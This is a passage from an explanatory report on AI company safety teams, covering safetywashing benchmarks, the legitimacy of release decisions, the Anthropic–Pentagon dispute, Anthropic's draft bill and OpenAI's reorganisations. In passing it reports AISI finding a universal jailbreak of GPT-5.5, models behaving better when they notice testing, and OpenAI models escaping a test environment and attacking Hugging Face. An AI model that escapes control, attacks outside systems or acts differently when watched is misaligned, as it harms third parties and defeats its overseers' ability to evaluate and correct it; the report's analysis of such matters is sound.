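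If all of this is true, safety work inside companies may be nearly useless, but that doesn't make it harmful. Critics give two further reasons to think it does harm. First, some safety research makes models more useful and therefore easier to sell, as happened with RLHF, the method of training models on people's preferences. Second, a safety team improves the company's reputation, which helps it hire idealistic engineers, attract customers and persuade politicians that strict rules are unnecessary. Karnofsky counts the hiring advantage as a benefit, but the critics fear it because the recruits will also build more powerful models.

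Critics distinguish how safe a company is from how safe it looks. If a safety team improves appearances much more than actual safety, the public may tolerate development that it would otherwise have stopped. Some critics would prefer companies to have no safety team and be open about their recklessness.

One objection is that this argument implies companies should spend less on safety, which sounds perverse. The critics can reply that spending less would be better only if it led people to restrict AI development, and they think it might. That is a large gamble, because if governments failed to act, the companies would carry on with fewer people looking for problems.

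Safety staff may also do good outside their research. They can report wrongdoing to the public, and engineers may take a danger more seriously if they have lunch with someone who worries about it. The critics answer that hardly any insiders have blown the whistle and companies are likely to keep the most sensitive information from junior staff.

Good safety work can also make a company look more dangerous. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it told the public that its own product could cause severe harm. A cynic would say the announcement also advertised the model's power. Both may be true, and the announcement could affect the public and customers differently.

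### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested one part of the critics' case in *Safetywashing* by asking whether common safety benchmarks really measure safety. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. If more capable models automatically score higher on a safety benchmark, a company can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

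The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, on which a higher score always meant greater safety, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% means that they are unrelated, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

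| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
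| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability or the computing power used in training.

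A company therefore can't use a better TruthfulQA score alone as evidence that its safety staff achieved anything. The researchers accuse Google DeepMind of a similar mistake with BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions have answers that are clear from the context. The test's creators included them for comparison with the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure, although scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

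The study compares different models, so it doesn't show that half of safety research is fake. A benchmark that is misleading for comparing models may still be useful for testing a new method on one model. For example, the Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, mostly reflects accuracy when used between models, with a correlation of 95.5%. But it can still show whether a particular technique has made the same model less overconfident. A property that correlates strongly with capability can also still be important, since people benefit from a more truthful model whatever made it so. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a badly designed test could also be unrelated to capability.

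The study also doesn't show that companies set out to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues suggest public relations as one cause, but they also blame researchers who describe their work as safety research to win grants, and a habit of assuming that anything a safety team publishes must be about safety. The study covered only models from 2024 or earlier and left out areas without established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden backdoors.

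More capable models in the study were more sycophantic and contained more information that could help someone make a weapon. Making models more capable won't solve those problems, so a company needs a safety team to work on them specifically.

### When a safety team increases total risk

A team can make each model safer and still increase the total danger if it also leads the company to build or sell much more AI. Suppose the team cuts the risk per unit of activity by a fraction f, but its presence raises the amount of activity by a fraction g. Total risk is then (1 − f)(1 + g) times what it would have been without the team, so the team reduces total risk only if g is less than f/(1 − f).

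These numbers are invented to illustrate the test. A company without a safety team carries out 100 units of activity, each with a risk of 1, for a total risk of 100. A team cuts the risk of each unit by 25%, to 0.75. If activity grows by 20% because of the team, total risk falls to 90. If it grows by about 33%, total risk is unchanged, and if it grows by 50%, total risk rises to 112.5.

An effective team can increase activity much more than a weak one before it does net harm. If a team cuts risk by half, activity would have to double to cancel the benefit, but a team that cuts risk by only 5% does net harm once it adds a little over 5% to activity. The critics' doubts about whether safety research works are therefore important to their conclusion, even though useless research isn't harmful in itself.

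The test assumes that risk rises in proportion to activity, which may be wrong for the dangers that matter most. If a single model could escape human control, the risk may depend on how soon a company builds it and whether anyone is ready, rather than on how many models the company sells. The test also has to count activity across the whole industry. Suppose the company in the example grows by 40%, so that its own risk rises to 105, but half of the extra 40 units come from customers who would otherwise have used rivals with no safety team. The rivals' risk falls by 20, so total risk is 15 lower than before.

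Nobody has measured g, and the evidence on it is indirect. RLHF is the best evidence that g can be large, because it gave people answers they liked better, and products people prefer are easier to sell. The evidence on regulation is less clear. Metcalf's group heard people in the industry say that self-regulation would keep government rules away, but their hope isn't evidence that it worked. The companies' example may have made California's law on safety frameworks possible, or it may have helped them avoid a stricter one.

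Defenders of safety teams reply that the companies would have grown just as fast without them. Customers want capable models, investors want returns, and each company fears falling behind its rivals. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and later released much more powerful models. If a safety team adds almost nothing to its company's growth, even a weak team is worth having.

This is probably right about much of the growth, but the Superalignment example is a poor test because OpenAI kept other safety teams. It is also hard to believe that RLHF added nothing to growth, since it made chatbots much more pleasant to use. Rivals might well have developed something similar before long, in which case the research made the growth happen sooner.

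The calculation is different for one researcher deciding whether to take a job. Investors and politicians can see that a company has a safety team, but most can't tell an excellent team from a mediocre one. A good researcher who turns down the job therefore weakens the team but hardly affects the company's reputation. A public refusal by hundreds of researchers would be harder to overlook, so some critics want the whole field of AI safety to stop recommending these jobs.

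## The case that companies lack the authority to make these decisions

A safety team that measured every danger correctly and did nothing to speed up AI development would answer most of the complaints from critics who think safety teams are useless or counterproductive. But the company would still be deciding how much danger other people have to live with, and being good at estimating a danger doesn't obviously give anyone the right to decide that.

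Medicine also separates skill from authority. A surgeon may know better than the patient whether an operation is worth the risk, but still needs the patient's consent. An AI company can't get consent from everyone its model might hurt. Governments usually set limits on everyone's behalf for other dangers of this kind, such as factory pollution or unsafe aircraft.

### Participation, procedure and results

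The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons why a government's decision might be legitimate. The people it binds may have taken part in making it, usually through elections, or the decision may solve their problems well. Scharpf called these input and output legitimacy. Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, later added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether officials reach the decision openly, listen to the people affected and answer for their mistakes. Schmidt thinks that a good procedure can't make up for missing participation or bad results, but that a secretive or corrupt one can undermine both input and output legitimacy.

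Both were writing about governments, the European Union in particular. Most company decisions don't need this kind of justification, because people who dislike a product can refuse to buy it. The theory becomes relevant when a company's decision endangers people who can't refuse the risk.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in 2026 is a good test of this argument. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. AISI's experts also found a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

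The public had almost no part in this decision. Customers could choose not to use GPT-5.5, but a hospital can't choose whether criminals use it to attack the hospital's network. AISI answers to an elected government, but it took part only as a tester and had no vote.

The procedure was better than nothing, since a competent outsider looked for faults and OpenAI responded to the findings. But OpenAI had no obligation to wait for a second test or to act on the result.

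A company's best claim to legitimacy is its results. OpenAI also monitors requests and closes suspicious accounts, so the release may have been perfectly safe. But results come too late to justify a decision in advance, and a good record is weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. If a company made ten releases that each carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, it would expose the public to a total risk of almost 10%, yet there would be about a 90% chance that nothing went wrong and its record stayed spotless.

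### Leaving the limit to the people at risk

Shakeel Hashim concluded in the Transformer article that no frontier developer should decide whether such a model is safe to release. On this democratic view, the people exposed to the risk, or governments acting for them, should set its limit. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much danger, but not a chief executive. A government can also weigh the risk against benefits that the company doesn't sell.

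It is harder to say which government should decide. A criminal can use an American model to attack a power company in Brazil, whose people have no vote in American elections. A company's caution can cause a similar problem. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to American organisations and AISI. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that this put them at a disadvantage. These institutions had no say in Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, just as the public had no say in OpenAI's decision to release one.

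Governments have begun to ask for a larger role. In 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking some AI companies to give the federal government 30 days to review frontier models before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Early access gives officials better information, but it doesn't in itself give them the power to block a release.

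A company might try to build the public interest into its own structure instead. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and since October 2025 a non-profit foundation has appointed the board of its for-profit company. On safety questions, that board must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its finances. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, doubts this will achieve much. He found that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, which makes it harder to hold the board to a commitment to safety. When he wrote in early 2026, all but one of the board members sat on both the foundation's board and the company's, so they were largely overseeing themselves.

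Ebrahim also blames the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who approved the new structure. If he is right, the result was poor even though public officials took part. A decision made by a government is more legitimate in one respect, but it does not guarantee that anyone will be safer.

### Safety as private values

Some people want companies to do less safety work without handing more of it to the state. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz listed "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he saw as a long campaign against technology. He also argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get rules that suited it.

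The same charge soon appeared in a draft executive order. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that the draft attributed state laws such as California's to proponents of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The draft also called the idea of catastrophic risk "purely speculative". Trump signed an order against state AI laws that December, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported in 2026 that his effort had stalled in the courts.

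These critics are right that safety staff make value judgements. Somebody has to decide whether a model will discuss a dangerous virus with a biology student, and the answer depends partly on how they weigh the student's education against a small risk of mass death. Voters did not choose the staff who make that decision, and when millions of people use the same model, the staff's preferences affect much of what the public can learn.

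But executives who release a model with fewer restrictions are also acting on private values, and no voter chose them either. Refusals and risky releases also affect different people. A student who gets an unhelpful refusal can try another company's model or a library, an option that someone killed in an attack aided by a model never had. This makes refusals easier to justify than risky releases, at least while users have several companies to choose from.

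Andreessen's argument about lost lives is a better reply, because a patient who dies waiting for a new drug is also a stranger who had no say. The argument applies to some safety measures much more than others. A year's delay in releasing a model that could speed up medical research might do real harm, whereas a filter that blocks questions about making weapons would not harm most patients. In both cases somebody has to compare the lives at stake, and Andreessen's argument doesn't show that a company has the authority to do so.

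### Warnings that help established companies

Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks many warnings about AI are both sincere and profitable. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry hold their views on safety "very genuinely". But OpenAI and Anthropic are spending enormous sums on models that cheaper rivals can soon match. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of these open models are Chinese.

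Rules restricting open-weight models could therefore protect the American companies' profits. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" that American companies were asking for slower development just as they came under price pressure. She also thinks their safety concerns are real. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accused others of using fear for commercial gain. When Anthropic warned about Mythos, he compared the warning to announcing a bomb and then selling people a bomb shelter. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he also had a commercial reason to say this.

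Andreessen Horowitz also stands to gain or lose from AI rules. Tech Policy Press' *White House circulates draft executive order targeting state AI laws* noted a resemblance, first pointed out by Hashim, between the draft order's plan to challenge state laws and a policy document from the firm. Everyone in this argument who understands the technology well may have money at stake.

A company's warning can be true even if the company has a motive to exaggerate. Other people can test the model, as AISI did with GPT-5.5, and open-weight models carry a particular risk because users can remove their refusals. The conflict of interest matters more when a company wants to write the rules, because it could choose requirements that it already meets and that a small competitor can't afford, even if every danger it describes is real.

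Von Thun and Sacks make similar accusations, but Sacks wanted fewer rules, while Von Thun wants public authorities to make the rules so that companies don't form what he calls a "safety cartel". He points to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. He also wants competition rules that stop AI companies from locking in their customers. His argument therefore supports the democratic objection more than the deregulatory one.

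### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government and Anthropic spent most of 2026 fighting over who should decide what the military may do with Claude. The Pentagon had been using the model under a policy written for government customers, but in September 2025 it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

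The company said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is a technical judgement that a developer is well placed to make. It objected to mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. A developer may be right about that, but it has no special expertise in rights and no special authority over them.

After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two laws. The label allows the government to exclude suppliers that could expose it to risks such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and told contractors not to use it in their work for the department. On 9 March, Anthropic filed one case in Washington and another in San Francisco, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States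 Department of War*.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the government's claim to authority most directly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the American people, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even without intending sabotage. This is the democratic objection to corporate power, applied to a company that wanted more caution than the government did.

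In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. National security, she wrote, is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that she noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would have been unlikely to do if it really feared sabotage. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. However, her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

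The company then lost in Washington, where a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the majority's concern that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The two judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because her case concerned a different law.

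Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

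Neither court decided whether a company or a government should set the limits on military AI. Lin ruled on whether officials may punish a critic, and the appeals court ruled on what the Pentagon may do under a procurement law. The government has the better claim to represent the people affected, because voters chose the president, but its procedure was much worse. Lin found that officials had acted in retaliation, and Anthropic says that Hegseth gave it neither the notice the law required nor a proper chance to respond.

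Anthropic also needed less authority to set its two limits than OpenAI needed to release GPT-5.5. A company that declines certain work leaves the customer free to go elsewhere and usually doesn't endanger anyone else. That becomes less true once an army depends on the product. The government's lawyers argued that models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to inspect as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If so, a commander has to trust the developer about how the model will behave in an emergency, and soldiers may die if that trust is misplaced.

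### Anthropic's draft bill

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic privately sent a draft AI safety bill to a few congressional offices. Politico published it on 16 October. The bill would require frontier developers to test their models, publish the findings and pay for independent evaluations. The argument that followed was mostly about how the government could stop a dangerous model.

Under the draft bill Anthropic has pitched, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.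 The department couldn't halt the model itself and would have to ask a federal court in Washington to do so.

The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, pointed out that the draft had no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

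Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours objected that these conditions would make the brake "very hard to pull". According to Wiblin, the Commerce Secretary would have to approve the case personally, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. He wasn't sure that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would qualify, because the danger had to be "present or impending".

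Wiblin also objected that the bill would shut out the states. It would override most of the main AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and it included a clause about stopping states from halting a model because of catastrophic risk. A drafting error seems to have left that clause unconnected to the rest of the bill, so the leaked text would have let states keep that power. Wiblin assumed that Anthropic meant to take that power away. If so, even if everyone in California's government thought a model might kill the state's population, they would have to hope that the Commerce Secretary went to court.

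Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left state laws untouched. The damage threshold came from California law, and the government would keep its other national security powers. Under a new provision, a court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. Cimino agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever used the power, but said courts should guard against its abuse.

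He compared the court procedure to the emergency rules for dangerous workplaces and chemicals. The comparison is weak, as thezvi argued, because an AI catastrophe may be irreversible. It would be safer to stop the model first and let the company challenge the order afterwards. The government has already done something like this without a proper procedure. In June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

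That experience, and the Pentagon dispute, gave Anthropic good reason to fear a government free to act as it chose. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought the draft "pretty reasonable", although weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in the House in July. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that even someone who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. Wiblin also understood Anthropic's fear.

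Distrust of the president doesn't explain why Anthropic would want to weaken the states. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court in Washington. A judge would still check the evidence, and the president would gain no new power, but one inactive or hostile official could no longer block a case. Cimino promised to revise the draft so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Wiblin noted that under this revision states still couldn't order a halt themselves.

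Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. Yeni Şafak calls the draft a contradiction of that position. The two would be consistent if the draft were itself a strong federal law, but it is hard to call it one when its power to stop models would be so difficult to use.

### Choosing a limit when the law doesn't

Until Congress passes a law, American companies will keep making these decisions. California's law on safety frameworks lets developers choose their own limits, and federal policy has relied mainly on executive orders and voluntary pledges.

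Suppose a company's staff find, just before release, that a new model gives novices some help with making a biological weapon. The company can release the model as it is, add safeguards first or withhold it. Each option sets a level of risk for the public, and no law requires the company to choose a particular one. Setting no limit on that risk is also a decision, and probably the most dangerous one available. If the company closed its safety team, the same executives, rather than voters, would still make the choice, but they would know less about the danger.

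The best answer to people who say that companies have no right to set safety limits is that a company that keeps building these models can't avoid choosing how careful to be. The critics may well be correct, but a company that accepts their argument still has to decide what to do with its model. It could stop building such models, which is the only option that adds no risk of its own, and the duty of care might require that if the danger were great enough.

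The argument that a company may decide because nobody with a better claim has done so doesn't justify making it harder for others to decide. A company can consistently set a strict limit for itself while asking Congress for a law on public disclosure. But its excuse is much weaker if it says it has to decide because no law covers the matter, and then asks Congress to stop California from deciding.

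## Whether safety should be a separate team or part of everyone's job

An AI company can set up a separate safety team with its own leader, or it can place safety staff among the people who train models and build products. Most AI companies do some of both, so the dispute is usually about particular jobs and who manages the people doing them.

The main argument for integration is that safety staff can change a training run while colleagues are still planning it, but not once the model is finished. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made this argument in July 2026 when he put the company's safety teams under an executive who also leads research. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Integration also keeps safety staff up to date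 with how the models work and makes it harder for engineers to treat safety as another department's problem.

People who prefer a separate team want somebody to look at all the evidence together. Suppose one specialist finds that a model is fairly good at breaking into computers, another that it is fairly good at deceiving people, and a third that it behaves better when it notices it is being tested. Each might reasonably call their result tolerable, but the combination is alarming. A separate team can also have a manager who isn't responsible for shipping the product. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date has a reason to play down bad news, and may also decide the pay of the person who reports it.

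Where safety staff work and who manages them are separate choices, although people often argue as if one settled the other. A safety researcher can work full time with the training team and still report to someone outside it. A central safety team that reports to the head of research may see work across the company but lack independence.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has tried several arrangements in three years. In July 2023, it announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

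*OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that the two men left within hours of each other in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and said it would spread the work across its research groups. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August.

When he resigned, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, cites reporting by Fortune that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. The team, Superalignment, had a name, two senior leaders and a public pledge, which is more than most safety teams get. But other people controlled the chips, so the team depended on them to keep the pledge.

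Many of OpenAI's safety staff left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit the company that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people can. By August, about 16 remained. He put this down to "people sort of individually giving up". This is one former employee's estimate. Some of these people left before OpenAI dissolved the team, so the reorganisation can't explain all the losses.

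OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for such systems. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that no frontier company, including OpenAI, was ready, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI moved the rest of his team into other departments.

Sam Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team a month earlier, on 25 September, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. It lasted 16 months, until OpenAI broke it up in early 2026. Achiam then became "chief futurist", and by August he had left the company. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission, so The Next Web is misleading when it calls the team Superalignment's successor. Seven people could hardly have taken over Superalignment's research programme, which was supposed to use a fifth of the company's chips.

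The Preparedness team, which measured catastrophic risks, changed more gradually. In July 2024, OpenAI moved its head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His replacement, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring and became an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair would change every year, had taken over all the governance. A former employee described the company's safety procedures as "very siloed" and said it had been hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

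In July 2026, Chen merged safety into research at OpenAI. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Chen mentioned the benefits of involving safety early, as well as a faster pace of work and "bigger coordination challenges", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

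The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report and later added a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI gave the same statement to other outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

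In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether these people are still a team. Constantin objects that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI could reply that Jain does, and that the Safety Advisory Group still sees the results in all three areas before a release. But Jain has other duties, and the group depends on what staff send it. The subjects OpenAI named are exactly the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, so nobody is clearly responsible for a danger that falls between or outside them.

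None of this shows which design works better, because OpenAI never kept one arrangement long enough to judge it, and each change coincided with departures, a new product or preparations to sell shares to the public. The constant change was probably harmful in itself. A researcher who gets a new manager every few months has to keep explaining why a slow project matters, and people forget who promised what. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relayed a report by Wired that the teams responsible for aligning the company's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. OpenAI needed those teams at the time to explain why the models had escaped.

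### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Other companies have also explained the end of a team by saying that its work would be integrated into the rest of the company. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had reduced it to seven. At the time, an executive told the team that more of the work would move into product groups, and that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

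Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company, but cut the people who showed product staff how to follow them. Those people had worked most closely with product teams, so cutting them hardly integrated safety into product work.

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to a group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The team had existed since 2019, but it reportedly had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could do anything. Breaking it up may therefore not have reduced its independence much.

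To judge whether a change like this integrates safety work or cuts it, an outsider would need to know how many people still spend most of their time on safety afterwards, and who can give them other work. Neither company published that information. A specialist who joins a product team and keeps working on safety may achieve more than before, but if her new manager can move her to a late feature whenever a deadline approaches, she may soon be doing ordinary product engineering.

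### When everyone assumes that someone else is responsible

One likely problem with making safety everyone's job is what social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this in 1968 with students who sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One voice, actually a recording, seemed to be having a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else was listening, 85% reported it before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could also hear.

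This argument against making safety everyone's job also applies to a company with a separate safety team, because staff may assume that team has dealt with the problem. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this among product managers, who decide what a product team works on and prepare the product for launch. The researchers interviewed 25 of them, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product roles. Some interviewees, usually at larger and more specialised companies, did little about responsible AI because they believed other teams had it covered. One said that a launch involved many teams and "so much bureaucracy", and supposed that his colleagues must already have approved the tool he was using.

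This finding matters because ethics workers and engineers have often described product managers as the people they need to convince. An ethics worker may be waiting for the product manager's decision while the product manager assumes someone in ethics has already made it. The study doesn't report what percentage thought this way, so the attitude could be common or rare.

The study's other results are more worrying for integration. About 77% of those surveyed said it was a problem for them or their team that what responsibility involves was unclear. One interviewee said promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". If a company gives safety work to people who are promoted for shipping, and doesn't change how it rewards them, they will probably do the parts that don't slow anything down. About 47% of respondents had taken steps to protect data privacy, but only 25% had audited an AI tool,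 and 14% had tested one by attacking it.

Leadership and written rules seemed to help. After adjusting for company size and industry, respondents whose employer had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having done adversarial testing. If 5% of respondents without a policy had done this testing, for example, those odds would mean that about 42% of respondents with one had, making them between eight and nine times as likely to have done it, not 14. The survey can't show that policies caused the testing, since a company that already cares about safety is likely to have both. Only about half the respondents were product managers, and many worked in fields such as manufacturing and retail, where few people have a reason to attack a model.

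Shared responsibility can work. Smith and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Sloane and Zakrzewski of German start-ups that made ethical practices work by treating them as a duty of each employee and of the group. Those companies could draw on a German tradition of making decisions collectively, which a Californian company can't easily copy. Writing down who has to do each task is a simpler remedy. It takes little effort and works whether safety is a separate team or part of everyone's job.

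### Risk officers at American banks

Banks have argued for much longer than technology companies about how to organise people who warn against profitable risks. A trader or lender brings in money now, while the losses may come years later, after the bonus has been paid. Many banks therefore have a chief risk officer, whose staff check the risks that other employees want to take.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether such staff make a difference. They scored the strength of risk management at more than 70 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. The score depended on whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also took account of the board's risk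 committee, including how often it met and whether its independent members had banking experience. Ellul and Yerramilli combined these measures into a single index using principal component analysis, the method that Ren and colleagues used to measure the general ability of AI models.

The researchers then measured tail risk, the danger of extreme losses, by how far a bank's shares fell on average on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

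This is the best evidence from any industry that the position of risk staff matters, because it compares many organisations over many years. It is still observational, though. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless loans, in which case the officer would get credit for the board's caution. Using the previous year's index makes it less likely that losses caused the change in risk management, but it doesn't rule out the influence of a bank's culture.

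The index also measures status more than separation. A risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive can probably get people to listen, wherever the rest of the risk staff work. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a head of safety who ranks with the head of research. Under OpenAI's arrangement of July 2026, the head of safety ranks below an executive who runs both safety and research.

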